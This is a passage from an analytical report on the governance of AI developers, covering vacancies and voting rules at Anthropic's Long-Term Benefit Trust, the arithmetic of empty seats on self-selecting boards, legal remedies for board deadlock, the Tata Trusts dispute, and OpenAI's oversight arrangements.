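The table lists Liddell as a Trust appointee by inference. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, and loops assigns him to the Trust by elimination. Kingston, a business ethics professor, thinks the company was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a Trust appointee when it announced the majority in April. But the prospectus lists her among the directors elected by stockholders, which favours the table's reading.

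In 2023 Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust did so before that deadline, but 17 months after it gained the right to a majority in November 2024.

The Trust's directors held a majority of Anthropic's board for 38 days. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April gave the Trust four of the seven directors, and Kreps stepped down on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. In its October filing, Anthropic says the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized members". This means a majority of the seats, so an empty seat counts towards that majority even though it carries no vote.

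The chief executive breaks ties, which makes the vacancy more harmful to the Trust. If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model and the three directors elected by stockholders wanted to release it, a full board would vote four to three for delay. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote would be tied three to three, and Dario Amodei, one of the three who wanted the release, would decide. He cannot break a tie when he has a conflict of interest, which would presumably cover a vote on his own job. No public record shows the directors voting in blocs like this, so the vacancy may have changed nothing in practice, but the Trust's majority is meant for disputes in which they would.

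The Trust had still not filled the seat in early October. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing of 26 October, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth outside director. This suggests, but does not prove, that the seat was still empty going into the flotation.

One of the three seats that stockholders elect may also have been empty. The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of them and left the third person to be named. If the Trust and the stockholders each had an empty seat, the Trust's directors would have outnumbered the Amodeis three to two.

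### What the rules say about trustees

Anthropic kept most of the Trust's rules private until it prepared to go public. In early October 2026, loops listed three relevant documents that the company had not published: the trust agreement, a voting agreement to which the Trust seems to be a party, and an investors' rights agreement. The voting agreement could in principle require the Trust to appoint particular directors. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's provisions as undisclosed.

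The prospectus disclosed somewhat more, including that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Because the Trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trustees must notify this committee before they choose a new trustee, so Amodei, a senior executive, can learn in advance who might join the body that oversees her.

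Little is public about what happens when the Trust runs short of trustees. The early descriptions by Anthropic and its lawyers give no minimum number of trustees, no deadline for filling a vacancy and no procedure for removing a trustee mid-term. Because terms last one year, the other trustees can decline to renew someone. The lawyers also mention an additional trustee, a Delaware trust institution that handles administration, but it has only narrow powers and does not help elect directors.

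Three trustees elected Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, so any quorum the Trust has cannot be higher than three. Any deadline for filling seats must be very long or have no effect, because at least one seat stayed empty for a year and a half.

### Who can override the Trust

From the start, stockholders have been able to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. Because the structure was an experiment, the company wanted to be able to correct a bad design. But it also wanted to make the Trust hard to undo when the stakes were high, so the votes required rose over time.

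AI Lab Watch found the thresholds in the 2024 charter. Stockholders could use either of two routes:

| Period | Route 1: each group votes separately | Route 2: all voting stock together |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the first investors' stock (Series A) and of other voting preferred stock | 75% |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred stock | 85% |

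Under either route, non-voting stock and the Trust's own shares did not count. Changing the relevant parts of the charter also required support from 75% of the directors. Two directors could therefore block a change on a board of five, six or seven, so the Trust was well protected once two of its appointees were in place.

The trust agreement is separate from the charter, and stockholders might have been able to change it without amending the charter. Morley and colleagues wrote that all the main documents used the same amendment procedures, so the thresholds for changing the two were probably similar. The charter in force in October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust on their own, according to loops, who concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

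Fried has doubts about such guardians, but he regards this override as the best feature of Anthropic's design. Gioino quotes him as saying that it constrains the guardians "because they don't want to be thrown out". Fried expected trustees to push the company in a certain direction but back off if investors strongly objected. OpenAI's investors have no comparable power over the Foundation.

Fried was speaking in June 2026, before the flotation changed who holds the votes. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot win a majority against them, let alone a supermajority. Mowshowitz noted that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees received their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. The old thresholds of 75% and 85% are a poor guide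 to the new arrangement because they applied to classes of stock and a balance of votes that the flotation replaced.

This weakens Fried's argument. The override used to protect investors from trustees who went too far, but it now depends on the founders, two of whom run the company and sit on its board. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and may well care more about the mission than outside investors do, but they are also the managers the Trust is supposed to check. They could threaten to override it in a dispute about their own conduct. They would need the employees' support, but employees can side firmly with a chief executive against a board, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

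The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. If the share disappeared or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to KSL. But they would answer to different people, and their duty to balance several interests gives them a lot of discretion.

### Is the Trust powerless?

In the best-known case against the Trust, a 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He suggested that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to override it. They might never need to, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid using them. He also suspected that the real figures would look bad, because Anthropic could easily have published a percentage instead of the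 word "supermajority."

The suspicion that Anthropic was hiding weak thresholds was reasonable at the time but largely wrong. Stein-Perlman, who had feared worse, read the charter and wrote in a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that he tentatively found the thresholds "super reasonable". He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some stockholders enforce the trust agreement, but an independent adviser told him that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Amazon and Google also look less threatening now, because the stock that Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold has no general vote.

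Anthropic defended the Trust as an experiment that it was not yet ready to offer as an example for others. The trustees were there for extreme events, such as a choice between evaluating a model for catastrophic risks and being first to market, and Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

Its lawyers stressed the trustees' access to information. Trustees can request whatever information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer information. The company must also notify them before certain major steps. The 2024 charter required five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes, and loops reports that the later version also covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. These rights are valuable, given how poorly informed OpenAI's former directors said they were.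 But trustees who object can't veto a step themselves. They have to act through their directors, who were not a majority from May 2026 until at least October.

A reader of Stein-Perlman's first post usefully distinguished a body that is ineffective by design from one that is ineffective in practice. The Trust's design looks fairly strong against outside investors and weaker against the founders. The Trust has elected at least three of the company's directors, including Hastings, the lead independent director, so calling it "powerless" is too harsh.

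The Trust's record is harder to defend. In 2024, even as he softened his view of the thresholds, Stein-Perlman called it "pretty concerning" that the Trust had replaced neither Matheny nor Christiano and had not filled a vacancy on the company's board. Both trustees' seats stayed empty for at least another year. The trustees already had the right to elect new members but were slow to use it, and no stockholder vote caused the delays.

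Bahl and Robinson praised the company's commitment to safety when they left, but in its own press release. No dispute between the Trust and Anthropic's leaders has become public, which could mean that the two sides agree, that the trustees avoid confrontation or that they settle their differences with the leaders in private. In June, Fried judged that the arrangement remained untested. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

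## Why do seats stay empty on boards that choose their own members?

The number of empty seats on a board depends on how often members leave and how long it takes to replace them. Members leave because of conflicts of interest and job offers. Demanding work, a lack of deadlines and rivalry between members slow the search for successors. Even modest delays leave a surprising number of seats empty.

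### The arithmetic of empty seats

If members leave at an average rate of r per year, each stays for 1/r years on average. If a vacant seat takes an average of T years to fill, one stay and the vacancy that follows last 1/r + T years on average. The long-run share of time that the seat is empty is therefore T/(1/r + T), which simplifies to rT/(1 + rT).

Suppose members stay for two and a half years on average (r = 0.4) and the board takes nine months to replace each one (T = 0.75). Then rT is 0.3, so each seat is vacant for 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the time.

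On a board with five such seats, an average of 3.8 are filled. If the seats empty independently of one another, the chance that at least three are vacant at any given time is about 8%. The chance that three particular seats are vacant while the other two are filled is 0.23³ × 0.77², or about 0.7%, and there are ten ways to pick the three vacant seats, which makes 7.3%. Four vacancies add 1.1%, and five add less than 0.1%.

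| Members in office | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 3 | 24% |
| Fewer than 3 | 8% |

This board has every seat filled just over a quarter of the time. If it needs three members for a quorum, it cannot act for about one month in twelve.

### Why real boards do worse

The calculation assumes that departures are independent, but on real boards they cluster. Several terms may end on the same day, or a quarrel may drive out more than one member. Suppose each seat is vacant 10% of the time in calm years and 36% in troubled ones, and half of all years are troubled. The average vacancy rate is still 23%, but the board now has fewer than three members about 13% of the time.

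It also assumes that a depleted board searches as fast as a full one. This is doubtful, because boards find most of their candidates through people they already know, and when a member leaves, the board loses that member's contacts. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the American nonprofit BoardSource found that 96% of nonprofits look for candidates through board members' networks and 88% through the chief executive's. *Trusteeship* (2025), a survey by the Charity Commission, found that 29% of charity trustees in England and Wales joined because the chair asked them and 6% because they answered an advertisement.

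Suppose the average fill time is three years divided by the number of sitting members. With four members, the board still takes nine months to fill a seat, but with three it takes a year and with two it takes eighteen months. If members leave at the same rate as before, and the last one always waits for a colleague to arrive before leaving, the board has fewer than three members about 24% of the time, nearly three times the original figure. The share of seats vacant rises less, from 23% to 32%. Small boards are especially exposed because losing two of five members removes 40% of the people who could find replacements.

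### Conflicts of interest and job offers

Conflict-of-interest rules disqualify some candidates and can force sitting members to leave. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its charter excludes anyone with "actual or perceived conflicts of interest" that could compromise their judgement (Oversight Board, 2023). Including "perceived" conflicts extends the exclusion to people who may be impartial, such as a professor whose laboratory once took a grant from Meta.

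Independent members are especially hard to find in AI, because many of the people who understand the technology best work for a developer, own shares in one or advise a government that regulates them. A board could relax its conflict-of-interest rules to get more candidates, but it would then have members with a stake in the decisions they review. Some delay in filling seats is probably worth accepting to keep the board independent.

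The same conflict-of-interest rules apply after a member joins. A good overseer of an AI company needs technical knowledge, judgement and standing with governments, and these qualities also attract employers. Three of the five people who left Anthropic's Trust did so because their other work conflicted with the role, and one of them went to Anthropic itself.

Board members may not see a conflict of interest when the organisation they oversee hires one of them. The Charity Commission's *Research with Trustees* (2026) asked 2,947 trustees about a charity that gives one of its trustees a paid job because that person did best at interview. The trustee will resign from the board on appointment. Only 33% recognised this as a conflict of interest, while 83% recognised one when a charity pays a trustee's business to do repairs at a discount. The resignation seems to reassure people, even though the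 conflict begins while the trustee is still on the board.

### Demanding work and missing deadlines

Most charity trustees are unpaid, which affects who can serve. In the Charity Commission's 2025 survey, more than half of trustees were retired, only 24% worked full time, and the average age was 65. A local charity can manage well with retired volunteers, but a body that oversees a fast-moving technology also needs people who are still active in the field, and they have less time to spare.

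Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* summarises BoardSource's 2024 findings, which also show that American nonprofits struggled to recruit board members because few people were interested, candidates lacked the right skills and board service took too much time. Pay would help with the lack of interest and the time demands. It would do less about the shortage of skills, and large payments from the overseen company would create a conflict of interest.

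A self-selecting board can find a new member under pressure, but it often has no deadline for doing so. The search takes effort now, while the harm from one more month with an empty seat is small and hard to notice, so members can keep putting the search off without ever deciding to leave the seat empty. The Oversight Board's charter, for example, sets a minimum of eleven members but no deadline for filling a vacancy. A board of twenty could lose nine members without falling below that minimum.

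### Who gains from an empty seat?

Members may also have a reason to leave a seat empty, because a vacancy gives those who remain more influence. On a board of five, a member's vote is decisive when the other four split evenly. If each of those four is equally likely to vote either way, this happens in 6 of 16 possible outcomes, or 37.5% of the time. On a board of three, under the same assumption, each vote is decisive 50% of the time.

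Going from five members to four does not change the 37.5%, because a majority still takes three votes. A single vacancy mainly helps people who want to block proposals, since any two members can now do so, whereas on a full board it takes three.

Most board members of ordinary charities probably don't leave seats empty to keep power for themselves. Their boards have little power, and a vacancy means more work for everyone else. The think tank Pro Bono Economics warned in a report that unfilled seats put the remaining trustees at risk of burnout, according to Civil Society's *New research reveals many charity trustee boards remain ‘incomplete’* (2024). The temptation should be greater on a board that can dismiss the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a member's motive for delaying an appointment is hard to prove.

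Factions have a stronger reason to wait. A board might have four members, split evenly in a dispute about the mandate, and an empty fifth seat. Someone proposes a well-qualified candidate with no known leanings, who is equally likely to join either side. Accepting this person gives each faction a 50% chance of winning control and a 50% chance of losing it to the other, perhaps for good. A faction that fears defeat more than it wants victory will prefer the empty seat. Both factions may reason this way and reject a candidate neither objects to personally.

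OpenAI's board in 2023 fits this pattern, although one case is weak evidence. The argument implies that evenly split boards should have the longest vacancies. A faction with a secure majority can appoint an ally, so a quickly filled seat is not always a sign of a healthy board.

### How common are vacancies at charities?

The best available figures on empty seats come from charities, though not all charities have self-selecting boards. In August 2024, NCVO, a membership body for English charities, surveyed 294 voluntary organisations. Its *Overview of charity trustee vacancies* reports that 79% had at least one empty board seat and 62% had two or more. At 35% of the organisations, a seat had been open for more than a year.

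Other surveys found somewhat fewer vacancies. Civil Society reports that 63% of charities in the Pro Bono Economics survey, published in November 2024, lacked a full board. *Board Recruitment, Renewal, and Resilience*, from CICP, a research project at Carleton University, found that 58% of Canadian charities had an open seat in May 2026. The figure was 76% for arts organisations and 51% for those relieving poverty.

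These percentages count boards with any vacancy, so the share of empty seats is much lower. The formula gives a rough idea of how much lower. In the Charity Commission's 2025 survey of 2,194 trustees, conducted in July and August 2024, 13% had been in post for less than a year. This suggests that about 14% leave each year, since a few newcomers will have left before the survey. The table shows the fill time that would produce each survey's result at that rate on a board of eight, a typical size.

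| Survey | Boards with an empty seat | Implied average fill time | Implied share of seats empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICP | 58% | 10 months | 10% |
| Pro Bono Economics | 63% | 11 months | 12% |
| NCVO | 79% | 18 months | 18% |

These estimates are rough because they apply British turnover to Canadian charities and assume that seats empty independently of one another. The Charity Commission also warns that its survey reached an unusually large number of chairs and treasurers. If they tend to stay longer than other trustees, true turnover is higher and fill times are shorter than estimated. Charities with recruitment problems may also be more willing to answer questions about them. BoardSource acknowledges in its *Survey collection* that its 2026 study used a non-random sample of chief executives and board chairs who chose to take part.

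Anthropic's Trust took an average of 13.5 months to fill a seat, which is within the range for charities. But it lost five members in about eleven and a half years of combined service, a rate of 0.44 a year per trustee, roughly three times the charities' rate. With these two numbers, the formula predicts that 33% of its seats would be vacant, close to the actual 30%. If its trustees had left only as often as charity trustees do, the formula would predict about 14%. Five departures are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that the Trust's turnover was unusually rapid, while its slow searches were fairly ordinary.

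Recruitment is also hard for organisations with more money and prestige. In the Canadian survey, 40% of large charities found it difficult to recruit board members and only 19% found it easy. Among small charities, 63% found it difficult. In BoardSource's *Leading with intent* (2015), 58% of American nonprofit chief executives already said it was difficult to find board members, up from 44% in 2012.

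In NCVO's *Impact of trustee vacancies on charities*, 35% of respondents said empty seats limited their ability to make effective decisions. The figure was 46% among the smallest charities, which usually have small boards.

### A board planned for forty members

Meta's Oversight Board resembles AI oversight boards more than most charity boards do. It oversees a large technology company, and its members are well-known experts who are paid for their work. Even so, it has been well short of its planned size in every published count.

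In *Capturing Feedback* (2019), Facebook expected the board to have about forty members when fully staffed. Under the plan in Harris's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), the company would help choose members until the board reached that number. The board would then run the selection itself.

| Date | Members | Intended size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 20 | About 40 |
| May 2022 | 23 | About 40 |
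| Early 2023 | 23 | About 40, cut to 26 that spring |
| July 2026 | 20 | 26, if the target has not changed |

The Oversight Board announced its first twenty members in May 2020 and took two years to add a net three. One of its leaders left in January 2023. One new member joined a month later, according to an update in Harris's *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* (2022). Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* still reported 23 members at about that time.

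That spring the Oversight Board dropped the plan for forty members. It said three years of experience had shown that 26 was the best number for timely decisions, with enough people for its panels and committees even if someone fell ill. This is a reasonable argument, since large groups deliberate slowly. The lower target also cut the shortfall from seventeen members to three without anyone joining. The board informed Meta of the new target but did not need its consent. A self-selecting board that can set its own size can therefore eliminate vacancies by lowering its target, which is one reason to measure decay against the size in the founding documents.

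Meta withdrew from the selection process at the same time. A committee of the board now picks the candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust, whom Meta appoints, formally approve them. By July 2026 the board was back to twenty members, six below its own target, though it may have lowered that target again (Oversight Board, 2026). The board had also grown slowly while Meta was helping to choose its members, so self-selection may not explain the shortfall. Still, the record suggests that pay and prestige are not enough to keep a board full.

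Term limits could soon leave more of the Oversight Board's seats empty. Members may serve at most three terms of three years, according to Carozza and San Martín's *Oversight Board Leadership Update*. The charter calls for appointments staggered over three years, yet seventeen of the members appointed in 2020 started their second terms on 1 April 2023. At least one has since left, and the others will all reach the nine-year limit in spring 2029, so the board may have to replace much of its membership at once.

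## Who can act when a board cannot agree or cannot fill its seats?

A board that is divided or has empty seats can often still act under its own voting rules, or under default law where those rules don't cover the situation. If neither allows it to act, someone has to go to court, and few people outside a self-selecting board have the right to do that.

### Three ways to get stuck

| Blockage | Example | Vote | Result |
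|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Four members, with a majority needed | 2 to 2 | The proposal fails |
| Supermajority out of reach | Five seats, one empty, with four votes needed | 3 to 1 | The proposal fails |
| Lost quorum | Five seats, three empty, with a quorum of three | 2 to 0 | The vote is invalid |

A casting vote, an extra vote the chair uses to break a tie, ends an even split but doesn't help a board without a quorum. A new member can help in all three cases, if the board can still appoint one.

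Vacancies also make supermajority rules stricter. If a five-seat board needs four votes to act, one member of a full board can dissent without blocking a decision. With one seat empty, each of the remaining four members has a veto. With two empty, the board can't act even if the remaining three agree.

How vacancies affect a quorum depends on whether the rules count all seats or only sitting members. The table below compares the two methods for a nine-seat board, assuming that a quorum is a majority and that a majority of those present can pass a decision.

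| Members in office | Quorum, counting seats | Fewest votes that can pass a decision | Quorum, counting sitting members | Fewest votes that can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | Cannot act | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Cannot act | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | Cannot act | 1 | 1 |

A quorum based on all seats, including vacant ones, stops a few remaining members from running the organisation, but may leave nobody able to run it. Basing it only on sitting members lets the board keep acting, but the last member left could decide everything alone. A sensible compromise is to count all seats for ordinary business and let the remaining members appoint new members without a quorum.

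### Delaware's rules for corporations

Delaware's default rules come close to that compromise. They matter because OpenAI's nonprofit, its commercial company and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. Under section 141 of the state's corporation law, a quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and a majority of those present decides. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the total. On a board of nine, three directors could then hold a meeting and two could carry a vote. A corporation without stock, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, can set an even lower quorum if its certificate of incorporation allows it.

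Under Section 223 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a majority of the directors still in office, or a sole remaining director, can fill empty seats even if they are too few for a quorum, unless the corporation's own documents provide otherwise. A Delaware board that loses its quorum should therefore usually be able to restore it if the remaining members agree.

The default rule is less useful when the remaining directors disagree. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election* describes a family company with nine directors whose five outside directors left during 1999. The remaining four, all siblings, were one short of a majority. Two of them refused to attend that year's shareholder meeting, and the other two asked a court to step in. Any three could have refilled the board under the default rule, but they seem to have been split two against two.

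When one class of stock elects particular directors, Section 223 also lets the remaining directors from that class fill its vacancies by default. The three directors whom Anthropic's Trust had elected could therefore have chosen a fourth themselves, unless the company's charter reserves that choice for the Trust.

If the directors in office make up less than a majority of the whole board, holders of 10% of the voting stock can also ask the court to order an election. A self-selecting nonprofit has no stockholders to do this.

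### Asking a court for a custodian

A custodian is a person whom a court appoints to take over some or all of a board's powers. Under section 226, Delaware's Court of Chancery may appoint one "upon application of any stockholder", according to Justia's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2021). One ground is that stockholders are too divided to elect directors. Another is deadlock among the directors, but only if it is causing or threatening irreparable injury to the business and the shareholders cannot end it, according to Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver*. In the 2022 case that article describes, the court found that the applicant had not met these requirements.

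Judges are cautious and slow to displace a board, but the remedy they order can be severe. An applicant generally has to show that the deadlock has lasted a significant time and that nothing less drastic would end it, according to *Delaware Custodians* (2022), a guide by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. At the translation company TransPerfect, both the two-member board and the stockholders were deadlocked. Delaware's Court of Chancery still refused in December 2014 to appoint an interim custodian before trial, according to Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery refuses to appoint temporary custodian for deadlocked company* (2014). In 2015, in the same litigation, the court ordered the sale of the company although it was solvent and profitable, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015).

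Section 226 also covers charities, and anyone who applies for a custodian over a charitable corporation without stock must send a copy of the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*. It is less clear who could apply in the case of OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware law generally treats the members of a corporation without stock as its stockholders, and when a board selects itself, the directors are probably the only members. An unhappy director might therefore be able to apply, but Microsoft and OpenAI's employees probably could not.

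That director would still have to prove serious harm to the organisation, so a court is better equipped to rescue a failing company than to strengthen oversight of a successful one. At OpenAI in 2023, for example, the directors could not agree on new members, but serious harm would have been difficult to prove because the business was growing fast.

### California's extra director

California has a milder remedy for nonprofits that serve the public. When an even number of directors are equally divided and the deadlock is harming or endangering the organisation, a court can appoint a provisional director, regardless of the bylaws. Any director can apply, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5225*.

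California has a similar rule for nonprofits that serve their own members. A provisional director appointed under this rule must be impartial, cannot be a member or creditor, and cannot be closely related to another director or the judge. The provisional director has all the powers of a director until the deadlock ends, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*.

A provisional director adds a tie-breaking vote and leaves the rest of the board in place. This seems to suit a board split evenly over a new member better than a custodian would. But section 5225 is written for California corporations, so it probably does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is based in California but incorporated in Delaware. The section also requires an even number of directors, and the foundation appears to have eleven.

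### The rules for trusts

Anthropic's Trust is not a corporation, so sections 141, 223 and 226 apply to the company but not to the Trust. Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that supplies default rules for trusts. Section 703 lets trustees act by majority when they cannot agree unanimously, and lets the others keep acting if one leaves (Maine Legislature, *§703. Cotrustees*). Under section 704, trustees need not fill a vacancy as long as at least one trustee remains (Massachusetts version, Casemine, *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 203E § 704*).

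These rules suit an oversight body less well than a family trust, where one competent trustee can look after the money. If these rules applied to Anthropic's Trust, its trustees could leave four of their five seats empty indefinitely without breaking any duty to fill them.

An even split is harder to resolve, since two trustees out of four are not a majority. The West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-7-703. Cotrustees* allows a trustee, the person who created the trust, a beneficiary or another interested person to ask a court to decide, which Maine's version does not. FindLaw's *Wyoming Statutes Title 4. Trusts § 4-10-704* also allows courts to add a trustee whenever they consider it necessary, even if no seat is vacant.

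It is unclear how much of this applies to Anthropic, because the Trust appears to be a Delaware trust and Delaware has its own trust law instead of the Uniform Trust Code. The trust agreement can also replace many default rules. Delaware's Court of Chancery supervises trusts and could probably intervene in a serious deadlock, but someone would have to petition it. A trustee is the most likely person to do so, since the Trust has no beneficiaries and investors may not mind a weak overseer.

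The company's own board is less likely to need a court, because the chief executive can break ties.

### The Tata Trusts

The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, have run into several of these problems since 2025. They own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's largest conglomerate, and nominate some of its directors. Ratan Tata, who had long led the group, died in October 2024. His half-brother Noel Tata took over as chairman of the trusts, and the trustees soon divided into factions.

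| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Keep Vijay Singh as a Tata Sons director | 2 | 4 | Rejected |
| October 2025 | Renew Mehli Mistry at the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust | 2 | 3 | Rejected |
| October 2025 | Renew Mistry at the Sir Ratan Tata Trust | 2 | 3 | Rejected |
| May 2026 | Renew Singh and Venu Srinivasan at an education trust | Not reported | At least 1 | Rejected |
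| September 2026 | Reappoint the chairman of Tata Sons | 4 | 1 | Declared passed, now in court |

The trusts had introduced a rule requiring annual reappointment of their nominees on the Tata Sons board once they turn 75. Singh, a former defence secretary, was 77. Noel Tata and Srinivasan, an industrialist, proposed him for another year. Mistry, Pramit Jhaveri, Jehangir H.C. Jehangir and Darius Khambata voted against, according to The Week's *Power struggle in Tata Trusts* (2025). Singh, also a trustee, stayed away because the vote concerned him.

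The next month, Srinivasan's own term as a trustee was about to expire. According to Outlook Business' *Will Tata Trusts Grant Mehli Mistry Lifetime Trusteeship*, Mistry agreed to renew him only on condition that all future renewals be unanimous, which was meant to protect Mistry's seat. Trustees close to Noel Tata doubted that this condition was legally binding.

Mistry still lost his seat. Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh opposed his renewal later that month, while two colleagues in each trust supported him, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Mehli Mistry ousted from Tata Trusts* (2025). By then the trusts were following a rule that renewals had to be unanimous, so one opponent would have been enough to block his. *Power Shift In Tata Trusts* (Mukesh, 2025) instead reports a three-to-three tie, probably because it counts Mistry's supporters across both trusts, which makes three people since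 Khambata sat on both.

On these figures, Mistry would also have lost a simple majority vote. Storyboard18's *Ratan Tata’s former confidant Mehli Mistry set to be ousted* (2025) lists six trustees of the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, who were split three to three. Mistry does not appear among those who voted on his own renewal, so his side had two votes against three. If Singh's term had ended first, Singh would have been removed in the same way. On an evenly divided board where members don't vote on their own renewal, the faction whose member comes up first loses control.

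The unanimity rule then worked against Noel Tata's former allies, Srinivasan and Singh. In May 2026 he voted against reappointing them at the Tata Education and Development Trust, according to IANS's *Noel Tata opposes Venu Srinivasan, Vijay Singh’s continuation at TEDT*. Outlook Business' *Tata Trusts Rift Deepens as TEDT Blocks Srinivasan, Vijay Singh Reappointments* reports that Mistry, still a trustee there, also voted against them. Giving every trustee a veto over renewals makes each sitting member easier to remove, even though the veto may appear to protect them.

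### Is one vote a majority of two?

The dispute reached Tata Sons in September 2026. Its chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, had written in August that he would not seek another term, and six of the trusts had asked the company to help set up a committee to find a successor. At the board meeting on 17 September, he announced that he had changed his mind. Four directors voted for him, Noel Tata voted against, and Chandrasekaran abstained.

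Article 121 of the company's rules also requires a majority of the trusts' nominees present to vote for such a decision. The two nominees present split, with Srinivasan voting for Chandrasekaran and Noel Tata against him. *What Tata Trusts’ suits in Bombay High Court say* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Harish Manwani, who was chairing that part of the meeting, used a casting vote to declare the resolution passed. The trusts objected that "Majority amongst two is two and not one" (The Hitavada, *Tata Trusts challenges Chandrasekaran’s reappointment*, 2026). The company argues that a majority requirement cannot mean unanimity, and that its rules let the chairman break a tie between the nominees.

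The trusts are right that one of two nominees is not a majority, but the legal answer depends on how far the chairman's casting vote extends, which the court has yet to decide. In any case, the trusts had weakened their own position by dropping Singh, their third nominee, in 2025. His vote would have settled the matter either way. Three nominees could exercise the trusts' veto by majority, but once there were only two, both had to agree before the trusts could support a proposal, and any disagreement led to a dispute over what the rule meant.

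The trusts sued in November to cancel the reappointment, stop the use of casting votes when their nominees disagree, and obtain 650 million rupees in damages. The Bombay High Court refused to halt the next board meeting but made the meeting's decisions subject to the outcome of the case, which returns to court on 21 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *Maharashtra Public Trusts Act enters Tata Trusts versus Tata Sons battle* (2026). On 30 November Chandrasekaran used a casting vote to approve a plan to list Tata Sons on the stock market, over Noel Tata's dissent, according to sources cited in The New Indian Express's *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026).

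So the majority owner is in court while the company continues with a plan that the owner's chairman opposes. Anthropic's Trust could face a similar problem, because it can elect directors but cannot cast their votes, and they may disagree with the trustees or with one another.

Indian charity law also gives a regulator a role. *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Srinivasan has asked the regulator for an inquiry, alleging that one of the trusts passed a resolution to stop him from voting on the chairman. In Maharashtra, people with an interest in a charitable trust also need the regulator's consent for certain lawsuits about it, and the regulator can take up to six months to decide. Business Standard's source said some of those involved were examining whether this rule affects the present case.

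### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

In the United States, state attorneys general are the main outside enforcers of a charity's purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual leverage in October 2025 because OpenAI wanted assurance that they would not oppose its reorganisation. The conditions they obtained give the nonprofit several powers that do not depend on the goodwill of the company's management.

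California's memorandum with OpenAI confirms the Foundation's control over the company's board. Stokel-Walker reports that it also lets the safety committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore overrule Altman or his designee, who makes the final decision on release under the company's procedures after an internal group assesses the model's risks.

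The arrangement also separates some overseers from the company. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only the Foundation. Of the three directors appointed in 2026, only Christiano does the same.

The appointments are therefore consistent with keeping the safety chair off the company's board. Whether two separate directors are enough for full compliance depends on how many each state's agreement requires. The two cannot outvote the other nine directors. Their main value is that they can question a release without also being responsible for the company's commercial success. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

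Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the arrangement works because, as Aprill also pointed out, OpenAI does not have to publish much about its governance. An attorney general can demand information that the public cannot get. But this enforcement depends on elected officials with many other duties, and the committee's power to halt releases is useful only if its members are willing to use it.

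### Why Musk's lawsuit failed

Private enforcement has had less success so far. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by building a for-profit business. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal.

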